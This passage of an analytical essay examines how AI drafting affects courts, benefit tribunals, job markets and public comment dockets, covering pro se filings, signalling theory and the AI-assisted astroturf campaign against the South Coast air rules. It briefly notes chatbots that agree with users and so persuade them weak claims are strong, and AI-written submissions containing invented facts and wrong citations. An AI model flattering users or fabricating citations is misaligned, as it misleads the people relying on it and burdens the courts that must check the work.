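Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that his style score flagged as AI-like with unflagged ones from the same period. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged cases more often ended before the defendant answered. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 for the others. The flagged cases did not have a higher win rate, but only 47 of them reached a clear judgment and about three of those plaintiffs won, so this comparison is very weak evidence.

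The two sets of results are compatible. Flagged complaints made up about 18% of the finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's comparison, so a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher among them would raise the overall rate by only 1.3 points.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the extra dismissals. Chatbots are good at producing citations, but federal judges look for specific facts that make a claim plausible. Easier drafting may also bring in weaker claims, and chatbots that tend to agree with their users may persuade people that a weak claim is strong. Timing could also explain part of the gap. AI use has been rising, so flagged complaints are probably newer on average, and recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately quick dismissals.

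### Debt, the pandemic and weaker enforcement

Georgetown Law argues that Shah and Levy overlooked older reasons people go to court without a lawyer. The first is economic hardship. US household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind on payments. People who can't pay a credit card bill get sued, and they can't afford a lawyer either.

The number of unrepresented defendants fell, although hardship would be expected to raise it. Hardship could still lead more people to sue without a lawyer, such as homeowners challenging a foreclosure or workers who have lost their jobs. But the share of pro se cases with a filing fee waiver, which the poorest plaintiffs can request, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. If hardship were the main cause, that share should have risen.

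The strongest evidence for hardship comes from the Great Recession of 2007–2009 and its aftermath. By Georgetown's reading of Shah and Levy's data, pro se filings grew by 42% between 2008 and 2012, and their share rose from 10% to 14%. But Shah and Levy cite earlier research that found a stable share over the same years. If Georgetown is right, a bad economy once raised the share by four percentage points without AI. Cohen-Sasson's flat trend before 2022 doesn't rule this out, because a temporary rise within a long period can leave the average trend nearly flat.

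Georgetown also points out that filings started rising in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. In the case database, the pro se share rose from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022. It had also been 14.1% in 2019, so this rise looks like a recovery from the pandemic. A recovery can't explain why the share then kept climbing to nearly 20%.

The third explanation is that federal agencies stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. A court attorney in Minnesota saw filings rise by half from around March 2025. These cutbacks coincided with the largest yearly increase, and civil rights is one of the areas with the most growth. But the pro se share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal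 2024, before the change of administration. Fiscal 2025 accounts for about 10,000 of the 18,280 cases above the old average, so weaker enforcement could explain at most just over half of the increase.

None of these explanations accounts for the AI-written text in the complaints, and none obviously accounts for the extra activity in cases where both sides have lawyers. But if AI explained all the growth, we would expect to see more AI-written text. About 35% of the pro se cases filed since ChatGPT's release are in excess of the old quarterly average, whereas the share of AI-like complaints rose by only 9.8 points in the two categories that Cohen-Sasson examined. For AI-drafted complaints to make up the whole excess, his score would have to miss about 70% of them. That is possible, and some people may also have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves. AI probably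 caused a substantial part of the growth, especially in fiscal 2024, which none of the rival explanations fits well. It is still unclear how much of the 2025 jump it caused.

### Suppressed claims

More filings may be a good thing. Many people with a real grievance never sued because they couldn't afford a lawyer or write a complaint, so the low filing counts of the past may not have reflected them. Georgetown objects to describing these people as a burden on the courts when they have found help they can afford. It also notes that companies use AI to file debt-collection suits in bulk, mostly in state courts, which adds to the courts' workload.

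Some of the evidence supports this view. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79.4% of the flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared before, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones, so most of the flagged complaints did not come from a few habitual litigants. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900, though not every settlement is worth much. Early dismissals also rose, from about 1,200 a quarter to more than 2,500.

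Cohen-Sasson describes the gain to date as access to drafting, which may not lead to a remedy. He adds that having a complaint heard can be valuable even if it fails. The falling share of fee waivers suggests that the gain has not gone mainly to the poorest.

Low success rates don't show whether the new claims deserve to be heard. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites research finding that pro se plaintiffs in federal courts lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, so most were losing long before chatbots. In the model, Ana's expected payoff of $1,500 could come from a near-certain win of a small sum or a tiny chance of a large one. Either claim adds a case that she wouldn't have filed before, so the difference doesn't affect the first premise. But whether a court may fairly keep her out depends heavily on which claim she has.

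### Eighty-four surges in 11 countries

Few other review bodies have data this good. Schmitz and colleagues took a broader and rougher approach, looking for surges across 12 countries and 13 areas of government, from benefits to public consultations. For each combination, a language model with web search proposed services that AI might be flooding, which produced 2,288 candidates. Models then searched for evidence and criticised what they found, and a researcher made the final decision. A service had to meet three criteria:

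- AI could plausibly make submitting easier, for example by writing a letter that people can send online.
- There was evidence that the number or type of submissions had changed.
- A government source or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI.

Eighty-four services in 11 countries passed screening. Officials themselves blamed AI in 58 of them. In 87% of the cases, people used AI to produce legal-sounding text with little effort but still handled the rest of the process by hand. Submissions became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%.

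These percentages apply only to the 84 cases, not to government services in general. The researchers collected only positive examples and excluded many candidates because nobody had publicly blamed AI, even though AI may have had an effect. Only 25 of the cases have figures for volume over time, and in some of those the rise began before ChatGPT was released. Officials are also more likely to suspect AI in a 40-page letter full of legal phrases than in a short form that a chatbot filled in, so the 87% and 90% may partly reflect how the cases were found.

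Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI drafting would require many officials in different countries to have made the same mistake independently. But the officials may not have reached their judgements independently. They read the same news, and those with a growing backlog may find it convenient to blame something outside their control.

### The German social courts

One of the 84 cases is the German social courts. Schmitz and colleagues cite a report that some of these courts had 55% more cases in 2025 and largely blamed AI. Statewide increases were smaller. New cases rose by 19% in Hesse, to 20,330, according to the annual report of the state's higher social court (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, *Die hessische Sozialgerichtsbarkeit 2025/2026*, 2026). They rose by 8% in Saxony (Medienservice Sachsen, *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*).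 In North Rhine-Westphalia, claims rose by 9%, to 66,308 (Justiz NRW, *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten*, 2026).

These increases look less dramatic compared with 2018, when Hesse had 27,879 new cases and North Rhine-Westphalia had 89,384 claims, both far more than in 2025. Hesse's peak came entirely from health insurance disputes, which more than doubled that year. So case numbers can change a lot for reasons unrelated to AI. But the recent growth is accelerating, and Hesse received 46% more cases in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier.

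Urgent applications, in which someone asks for a provisional order because they can't wait for the main case, have grown most. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that from January to July 2026, urgent applications against job centres, which pay unemployment benefits, were up 125% nationwide, while ordinary suits were up 19%. According to *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026), the president of the Federal Social Court attributes the growth in urgent cases to AI and fears that it could block the courts. Regional reports, such as ntv's *KI-Anträge sorgen für Klagewelle am Sozialgericht* (2026) and Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026), also link the growth to AI.

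The study that Sell discusses suggests financial pressure on people with low incomes as one possible cause of the increase, and welfare groups say that job centres have become harsher. In 2025 about a third of the suits against job centres led to a full or partial correction, and half of the successful objections were due to mistakes or omissions by the authorities. These cases look more like claims that people previously held back, or that only recently became justified, than like spam. In Saxony, claimants' success rate in cases decided by a judge fell from 23.4% to 21.2% in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, but it had been falling since 2022. If chatbots are bringing in weaker claims there, the effect so far is small.

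Hesse's higher social court attributes the larger number of cases mainly to the weak economy and rising living costs, and expects benefit reforms to add more. It says AI has instead increased the work in individual cases. Claimants pay no court fees, and those on basic benefits struggle to find a lawyer who will work for the statutory rate, so they turn to chatbots. Judges then have to work through very long submissions, some with invented facts and wrong citations. When judges ask a question, the reply may be another long AI-written text that answers incompletely and contains new wrong citations to check. Neue Richtervereinigung (2026), a German judges' association, warns that claimants may wait longer as a result, because courts have to examine AI-written arguments as carefully as any others.

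## Effort as a signal of merit

The second premise is that officials can no longer judge which submissions deserve attention by how the text looks. This is a loss only if they could do so before. Economists have a theory of when effort reveals something about the person making it, and they have observed such a signal weaken on one large job platform.

### Signals, cheap talk and ordeals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked what employers can learn from an applicant's education when they can't observe ability directly. In his simplest example, the employer values one group of workers at 1 and the other at 2. Reaching education level *y* costs the less able group *y* and the more able group *y*/2, where the cost includes time and strain as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a required level *k* and 1 to everyone else. Less able workers skip the education if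 2 − *k* is less than 1, and more able workers get it if 2 − *k*/2 is more than 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups perfectly, although the education in the example makes nobody more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

Cheap talk is a message, such as "My claim is strong", that the sender can give without effort or expense, whether it is true or false. It can still inform when both sides want the same thing, as when a patient tells a doctor where it hurts. Spence (2001), in *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets*, says that signals are simple in such cases and that the difficulty starts when interests diverge. For example, a claimant with a weak case wants the judge to think it is strong.

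An ordeal sorts people in a different way, by how much they stand to gain. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the word for a pure burden that people must bear to qualify for a benefit. If one person would gain 100 units from the benefit and another only 10, a burden of 11 units for each keeps only the second away. Eyal and Herlitz give long waits, travel and form-filling as examples.

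The hours spent on forms and rules when writing to a review body are mostly an ordeal. The quality of the text is closer to Spence's signal when a good case is easier to write up. For example, a worker with real payslips can copy the dates and amounts, while someone without them has to invent a consistent story.

### A worked example

Suppose a claimant with a good case expects 60 from filing and one with a bad case expects 15. People file if they expect to come out ahead.

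| | Good case | Bad case |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting costs 30 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 15 − 30 = −15 |
| Drafting costs 5 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 15 − 5 = 10 |
| Drafting costs 5, plus a fee of 25 | 60 − 30 = 30 | 15 − 30 = −15 |

Suppose 100 people have good cases and 300 have bad ones. If drafting costs 30, only the people with good cases file. If it costs 5, all 400 file, and the share of good cases falls from 100% to 25%. The court then has four times as many cases and can no longer infer anything about a case's merit from the fact that it was filed.

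A fee of 25 restores the sorting of good cases from bad. It is also less wasteful than the old effort, because the court receives the money, whereas the hours of drafting benefited nobody. But a claimant with a good case and only 20 in cash can't pay it, even though filing would leave them 30 better off. Any fee above 10 keeps the bad cases out, so a fee of 12 would be enough and would let this claimant in. A real court doesn't know these amounts, though, and they vary with what is at stake. If a bad case over ten times as much money is worth 150, a fee high enough to deter it would also keep out the good case worth 60.

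The example assumes that people know how good their cases are. Someone with a bad case who thinks it is worth 40 would have filed even when drafting cost 30. Effort screens people by what they expect to gain, so it stops people who underrate a good claim and lets overconfident people file. Almost all federal plaintiffs without lawyers lost their cases long before chatbots existed, so effort probably never separated good cases from bad ones nearly as well as it does in the table. The somewhat higher dismissal rate of AI-like complaints fits the example, though it has other possible explanations.

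### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

The best direct evidence on writing as a signal comes from Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and strangers apply with a price and a short written proposal. Nobody has measured how much judges used to learn about a case from how well the complaint was written.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, analysed about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model grade proposals on nine questions, such as whether the worker had clearly read the job post and understood the task, and gave the questions about tailoring double weight. A proposal scored zero for tailoring if the worker had copied almost all of it from another proposal. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application, which averaged a minute and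 a half.

Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better on this score raised a worker's chance of being chosen as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value a high score, because workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. By 2024 the same improvement was worth as much as a $15 price cut, and the score no longer predicted who would do the job well. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the ones that took longer scored lower.

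Galdin and Silbert then used data from before ChatGPT to estimate a model of the market and simulated what would happen if employers could learn nothing from proposals. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tend to charge more, so they lose out when employers can compare only price and reputation. The total gain to workers and employers falls by 1%, because the workers hired charge less, which partly makes up for their lower ability. These figures describe a possible end point, since the simulation removes the signal completely, whereas its measured value to employers fell by about 40%.

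In a second study of the same site, *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) examined a button that writes a tailored proposal. Freelancer.com introduced it on 19 April 2023, only for workers on certain paid plans. The researchers followed 5.8 million bids over eight months around the launch and compared workers who had the button with workers who didn't. They measured tailoring by the overlap in distinctive words between a proposal and the job post. Using the button raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Workers who had previously written generic letters gained the most from access, and people sent over three quarters of the AI drafts within a minute of clicking.

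After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from employers) weakened by 52% overall and by 36% for proposals written without the button. Some of those workers may have used ChatGPT, but employers couldn't see who had used which tool and seem to have trusted all tailored letters less. They relied more on reputation, whose link with callbacks grew by 22%. Tailoring had never explained much of the variation in callbacks (under 0.03% on this simple measure), which may be one reason the shares of jobs filled and completed did not change.

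Evidence from elsewhere mostly agrees. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that language models improved weaker applicants' cover letters the most, but the improvements were in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters, so these applicants got no more interviews. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) summarises an experiment in which applicants' access to ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate. It also cites contrary evidence from a field experiment in which an older kind of writing aid, which did not generate text, got jobseekers hired more often, with no sign that employers were less satisfied. Bad English can hide ability, so correcting it may have made those jobseekers' ability easier to see.

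### What carries over to review bodies

Effort can help a review body in two ways. It can deter people with weak cases from submitting, as in the worked example, and it can help an official judge the texts that arrive. The job studies mainly measure the second effect. Their evidence on the first is a rough comparison, in which applications per job on Freelancer.com rose from 29 before ChatGPT to 63 afterwards, even though the site limits how many bids a worker can make each month. Without such limits, the rise might have been larger.

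Employers could ignore most of those applications. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers seriously considered about 12 per job before and 17 after, so the share they considered fell from roughly two fifths to a little over a quarter. When a signal of merit fails, an employer risks hiring a worse coder, while a court faces more work because it must answer every complaint.

Readers of complaints also want to know something different from readers of proposals. A coder who takes care over a proposal will probably take care over the code, but a carefully written complaint about a broken boiler doesn't make it more likely that the boiler is broken. Spence noted that a signal can be informative for some jobs and not for others, because it has to be easier to send for people with the particular ability that matters. Presentation was probably always a weaker guide to merit in complaints than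 in proposals, so review bodies had less to lose. But officials who distrust polished letters in general, as the employers did, will also give less credit to someone who spent a weekend writing one unaided.

Academic peer review is a closer comparison because scarce experts must check what strangers send. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) models an editor who can see how ambitious a paper is but not how good the researcher is. Ambitious work used to be hard for weaker researchers to imitate. As AI makes it easier, the editor has to demand more ambition to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones, and reviewers have to check all of it. Eventually the burden of extra checking outweighs the benefit of sorting, and the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. If the editor could see researchers' quality directly,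 making research easier to produce would not cause this harm. Reviewers in the model also volunteer less time as their work becomes less useful, an effect that matters less for salaried judges and examiners. Achim cites one finding that suggests the signal has already reversed in places: more sophisticated prose went with a lower chance of publication among manuscripts written with AI help, but a higher chance among human-written ones.

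Making writing easier can make honest people work harder. Vaccari (2026), in *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, shows that when weaker senders can imitate more easily, stronger ones may have to produce so much more to stand out that the extra work outweighs what the tool saves them. Using Spence's numbers, suppose AI cuts the effort per unit from 1 to 0.6 for the weaker group and from 0.5 to 0.4 for the stronger. The lowest requirement that keeps the weaker group out rises from 1 unit to about 1.67, and the effort the stronger group needs to meet it rises from 0.5 to 0.67. For a review body, the extra output would mean longer submissions to read. Officials do report longer submissions, although chatbots also write at length when nobody is trying to stand out.

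More sophisticated scoring of texts may not help. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) proves that as applicants differ more in their ability to manipulate a written report, the benefit of using those reports shrinks towards zero under any screening rule. This is a problem for triage software that ranks letters by how convincing they are, but not necessarily for software that ranks them by facts officials can check.

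### Money, education and free time

Many people would not miss effort as a signal of merit, because a well-written objection often showed that its author had a degree, a lawyer in the family or spare time. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that a restriction works only if it burdens impostors much more than the people it is meant to help. Paperwork can easily do the opposite, because people who are ill, poor or new to the language may need help most and find the form hardest.

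Suppose drafting takes half of the 100 good claimants 70 units of effort instead of 30, because they left school early or work two jobs. Filing is worth only 60 units to them, so they don't file. When a chatbot cuts the effort to 5 units for everyone, the share of good cases falls from 100% to 25%, but their number doubles from 50 to 100. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether hearing each additional good case is worth reading the six bad ones that come with it.

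University admissions provide some evidence that good English had been part of the signal. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied 7,462 applications to a US master's programme. The programme banned AI, but by 2025 a detector flagged at least one essay as mainly AI-written for 56% of all applicants and 69% of international applicants. Essay quality rose after ChatGPT's release, most for international applicants, and much more in grammar, style and clarity than in substance.

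Despite the polish, each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission among similar applicants, although unmeasured differences may explain some of the gap. In a separate test, five admissions officers could often recognise AI writing, and they gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers controlled for quality. Given one AI essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. That is well short of reliable, so they also suspect some people who wrote every word themselves. If officials at a benefits office react the same way, a claimant who uses a chatbot to make up for weak English could be penalised for seeming to use AI instead.

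Defenders of the effort that drafting used to require can reply that even a poor signal of merit limited volume. Suppose this effort is unrelated to merit and stops three in four would-be claimants at random. Of 400 would-be claimants a week, 100 file, 25 of them with good cases, and a tribunal with room for 120 decides them promptly. Without the obstacle, all 400 file and the backlog grows by 280 cases a week. A body that loses its accidental limit therefore needs another limit, more capacity, or less work per case, even if effort never indicated merit.

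The reply explains why the overload is real but does little to justify the old arrangement, which was fast partly because 75 people a week with good cases gave up. A lottery would have kept the queue just as short without favouring the educated. Yet hardly anyone would accept a lottery for access to a court, and it is hard to see why an obstacle that works like a lottery, but with worse odds for the poor, is more acceptable because nobody designed it.

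### What could replace the well-written letter

Premise 2 is about prose, but officials can ask for other kinds of evidence. Vaccari distinguishes written output from "hard" evidence, such as a supervised work trial, where AI can do less of the work and able people have a larger advantage. A review body might similarly ask for hard evidence.

Verifiable facts are the most obvious candidate. A wage claim can consist of a start date, an hourly rate, the hours worked and a payslip. Someone whose employer underpaid them can supply these in minutes, while someone else would have to forge them and risk being caught. The evidence is therefore harder to supply without a valid claim, as Spence's theory requires. AI can also help with forgery, so records sent directly by a bank or payroll system are better evidence than a scanned document. Software can do much of the comparison between the claim and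 the records, and an official can check its result more easily than a summary of a forty-page letter. Such facts settle less in disputes about whether a dismissal was fair or a tower would spoil a street.

A deposit that the body returns to winners separates good claims from bad ones better than a flat fee does. Suppose the claims in the worked example are for 75, and good cases win 80% of the time and bad ones 20%, which gives the same expected gains of 60 and 15. A deposit of 15 then costs a good claimant 3 on average and a bad one 12. After 5 for drafting, the bad claimant expects to lose 2 and doesn't file, while the good one expects to gain 52. With a flat fee of 12, the good claimant would expect to gain only 43. But claimants must still pay the 15 in advance, and someone with little money may not risk it even on a strong case. The deposit also depends on the body deciding accurately,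 because a good claimant who wrongly loses also loses the deposit. Achim considers a fee that instead depends on how much a submission attempts, which would at least make the 4,000-page letter more expensive than the short one.

Employers on Freelancer.com turned to track records. Spence's theory was about people who enter a market too rarely to build a reputation. Most claimants fit that description, including most of those who filed the AI-like complaints in *The New Pro Se*, and officials who treated the lack of a track record as a bad sign would shut them out. But law firms, patent attorneys and debt collectors file often enough to build one. If a body found an invented citation in a firm's filing, it could check that firm's next ten filings more closely.

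A hearing is the nearest equivalent to a supervised work trial. A few questions by telephone can show whether a person knows the facts in their letter, whoever wrote it, although people who are nervous or speak the language poorly may do badly despite a good case. In Vaccari's model, greater capacity for hard evidence can leave the reader knowing less, because a dominant AI company responds by changing which customers it serves. This seems unlikely to affect a tribunal, since chatbot companies hardly consider tribunal claims when setting prices. Staff time is a more immediate limit. A fifteen-minute call with each of the 400 claimants in the example would take 100 hours, so a body that is already behind could make calls only where the papers leave real doubt.

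## Public comments and the duty to consider them

Premise 3 is that a review body must consider everything people send it. US federal rulemaking is a good test, because the duty is written into law and some proposals attract tens of thousands of comments. The duty covers the points people raise, regardless of how many letters contain them, so an agency can answer ten thousand copies of a letter once. But it first has to identify the copies, and AI makes that harder.

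### How a federal rule is made

Most federal agencies write regulations under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office on how the tax authorities make rules, sets out the main steps. With the possible lawsuit added, they are:

1. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
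2. Anyone may comment, usually through the website regulations.gov. In a random sample of ten tax rules, people had a median of about two months.
3. The agency considers the comments and decides whether to change the proposal.
4. It publishes the final rule with an explanation that responds to the comments, generally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.
5. People whom the rule harms can sue, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency's reasoning was "arbitrary" or "capricious".

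The agency must consider all relevant material in the comments, but courts require it to answer only "significant" ones. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court described these as comments that raise a relevant point and, if correct, would call for a change in the proposed rule. An agency therefore has to answer a single comment saying that its cost estimate counts every furnace twice, but not a thousand comments that say only "I hate this rule."

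Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the Act also does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Both used to read and answer comments as federal officials. An agency's leaders may still make the political choice to back down when they see strong opposition.

### Copies and paraphrases

Comment volumes were growing long before chatbots. Marcum and Paine found that regulations.gov published an average of 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025. The growth came from increasingly frequent huge organised responses to a small number of dockets (the public files for each proposal), as agencies did not open more dockets. Most proposals still get few comments. In GAO's sample of ten tax rules, one received 11,050 comments and the median was about 14.

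The largest docket, which was not on regulations.gov, came in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules against internet providers blocking or slowing websites. About 6% of the comments were unique, and millions carried false or borrowed names. The FCC went ahead with the repeal. In court, a few specific objections had more effect than the millions of form letters. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but told the FCC to reconsider three matters, including the effect on public safety, which public safety officials had raised in their comments.

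Even the reported number of comments can be wrong. The regulations.gov form used to ask how many people an attached file represented, and the site added the answer to the public total. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test comment that raised one docket's count from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on proposed changes to federal grant rules when the true count was about 164,000. The agency that runs the site removed the question in September 2026. The inflated total would have misled anyone who treated comments as votes, but it did not change which arguments agencies had to answer.

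Software can easily group form letters by splitting each one into overlapping runs of, say, five words and measuring how many runs two letters share. If someone adds a sentence about her grandchildren to a 200-word form letter, nearly all the original runs remain. An official can read the form letter once and then read only the additions.

This fails when a chatbot writes each letter afresh. "The rule would make my furnace cost more" and "Replacing my heater will be more expensive under this proposal" make the same point but don't share two consecutive words. Newer software can group them by meaning. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. But it might also group them with "The rule would make my furnace cost more, because my building's wiring can't carry a heat pump", which adds a fact. A broader definition of "similar" saves more reading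 but hides more of these additions.

Suppose 30,000 people comment on a proposed rule and each comment takes five minutes to read. If 95% are copies of three form letters, officials have about 1,500 different texts to read, which takes 125 hours. If the organizers use AI to word every letter differently, officials have to read all 30,000, which takes 2,500 hours. Ten people could do that in a little over six weeks. A large agency could manage this for one important rule, but probably not for every rule.

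### Tens of thousands of comments to the tax authorities

An Internal Revenue Service (IRS) proposal of August 2023 on digital assets such as cryptocurrency drew 44,821 posted comments, and one of December 2023 on a tax credit for clean hydrogen drew 29,989. Interest groups gave their members templates for the hydrogen comments. Some commenters on digital assets said they had written with AI, while others complained that AI-written "spam" would make it harder for the agency to hear them. IRS officials told the Government Accountability Office that AI adds to their work because it words each comment differently even when people make the same point.

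Still, neither docket substantially delayed the rules. Officials said they had enough staff at the time, and they issued final rules on both subjects within about a year and a half. They had software for finding near-duplicates, but it had no AI features and they had used it on only about five proposed rules. Setting up accounts and uploading the comments sometimes took longer than sorting the comments by hand. As of January 2026, the IRS had no AI system for analysing comments on its rules.

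The IRS therefore met its duty to consider a large number of comments, some of them AI-written, without using AI to review them. This is good evidence that tens of thousands of comments don't force an agency to delegate the review to AI. It is weaker evidence about the future, because the comments responded to proposals from 2023, and a campaign could now produce comments that vary far more at little cost.

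GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for identifying and handling mass comments, including AI-written ones. The Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, refused. It said its guidelines were intentionally flexible and reflected long experience with mass comments, though GAO found no specific guidance on them in the IRS manual. GAO has the better argument on duplicate comments, since finding them saves work. Identifying AI-written comments would help less. The IRS says it cannot do so, and its officials accept that they must consider a unique comment whether or not AI wrote it.

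Comments that raise many separate objections could be a bigger problem. Some people GAO interviewed were concerned that submitters use comments to preserve arguments for a later lawsuit. A law firm that used to pick its ten best objections could have AI look for 200. If each is plausible enough to need an answer, that one comment could take more work than 20,000 paraphrases of a single complaint, and grouping similar comments would not help.

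### The South Coast air district

The best-known recent dispute over suspicious comments involves the South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD), a regional body that regulates air pollution for 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. It makes its rules under California law, so the federal Act doesn't apply. Its board members, some of them local elected officials, vote on each rule and may consider how many people object.

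In 2025 the board considered two rules that would have set rising sales targets for electric furnaces and water heaters and charged fees on gas models, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district estimated that the rules would eventually cut smog-forming pollution by six tons a day and prevent about 2,500 early deaths. Opponents objected to the cost and the strain on the power grid.

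More than 20,000 emails against the rules arrived through CiviClick, which advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a republished Los Angeles Times investigation, traced them through public records. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, a leading opponent of the rules. He did not say who paid for the campaign.

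CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If each email came from a different person, about 4% of those contacted responded. That rate is plausible for a well-targeted campaign, so the number alone doesn't prove fraud.

Some of the emails looked odd. One thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Several appeared to be from different people but came from a single CiviClick address. According to Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, staff contacted 172 of the named senders, and only five replied. Two confirmed they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about the one sent in their name.

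Three denials justify an investigation, but they are too few to estimate the share of false senders reliably. Even if the five people who replied were a random sample, that share could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't random, because someone whose name was misused may be keener to reply, or may take the district's message for a scam. The district said it could not draw a definite conclusion. To estimate the share to within ten percentage points, it would need about 100 replies, which at the same response rate means contacting well over 3,000 people.

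The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5 on 6 June 2025 and sent them back to a committee. Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* described the vote as a decision to consider more alternatives. People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, since most items receive fewer than ten comments. Klink, the consultant behind the campaign, also said that CiviClick had made the difference, but he has an interest in saying so.

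The members had other reasons to vote no. Klink counted almost 40 local governments against the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. About 250 people joined the meeting, with speakers on both sides. *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling*, from the Orange County Board of Supervisors, reports that members who opposed the rules cited the cost to households and credited the people who spoke against the rules. Still, two members changing sides would have reversed the vote, so even a small influence could have mattered.

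It is also uncertain whether AI wrote the emails. Clevinger later denied using it in this campaign, though he confirmed that CiviClick offers AI tools for personalising messages. The district's public record doesn't show whether AI was used. The comment letters South Coast AQMD posted include about 850 in batches with titles such as "Various (217 in opposition)", so most of the 20,000 emails are evidently missing.

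Twenty-two state and local officials asked California's attorney general and four district attorneys in March 2026 to investigate, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). The Sierra Club, which supported the rules, sent the letter and called all 20,000 comments AI-generated despite the company's denial. No formal investigation had begun when Takemura reported on the case that month. The district was considering checking senders more aggressively and setting up a secure website for comments.

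The officials' letter also covered a similar campaign in the San Francisco Bay Area, where a business group had used another platform, Speak4, to email the local air board. At least ten people said they had not written the emails sent in their names. "This was forged. I never wrote the letter," one of them said. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the software company sent at least 85 letters. The air board's staff later recommended delaying a rule on gas water heaters by a year. Eighty-five letters would take an official a day to read, so faster reading would not have helped with the danger in that case, which was deception.

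### Agencies that read with AI

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Transportation have already used AI to sort and summarise public comments. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) used a language model for its own report, to find the main themes in public suggestions for new tax rules. GAO reported five themes and noted that a different method might find others.

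Random sampling measures public opinion well, but it is a bad way to find a point that only one comment raises. Suppose officials read a random sample of 1,000 comments out of 30,000. A point that 300 people make will appear about ten times in the sample, so officials will almost certainly see it. A point that only one person makes has a 1-in-30 chance of appearing. Missing that point would do little harm in a general survey of opinion, but in a rulemaking it could lead to the rule being overturned.

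An AI tool can process all 30,000 comments but may still miss significant points. Suppose a docket contains 12 such points, each made by only one person, and the tool has an independent 90% chance of catching each. The chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.9^12, or 72%. If it has a 99% chance of catching each point, the chance of missing at least one is still 11%. An agency could measure how often the tool misses points by adding test comments with known points to a copy of the docket and checking how many the tool reports. It should run the same test on its staff, because people who have read 500 similar letters also miss points.

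If an agency misses a significant point in a comment, the final rule won't answer it, and an opponent can show the comment to a judge. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that former federal officials warn courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a concern that AI could make decisions harder to explain and defend. IRS lawyers told GAO that they would first have to assess whether AI analysis of comments met the Act's requirements.

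The risk depends on which step the agency delegates to AI. If a tool groups near-identical letters and an official reads whatever differs, little can go missing. But if a tool summarises the docket and officials read only the summary, they can't notice what it left out. The law therefore gives agencies reason to use AI to find the points in a large docket, but to have officials decide which ones matter.

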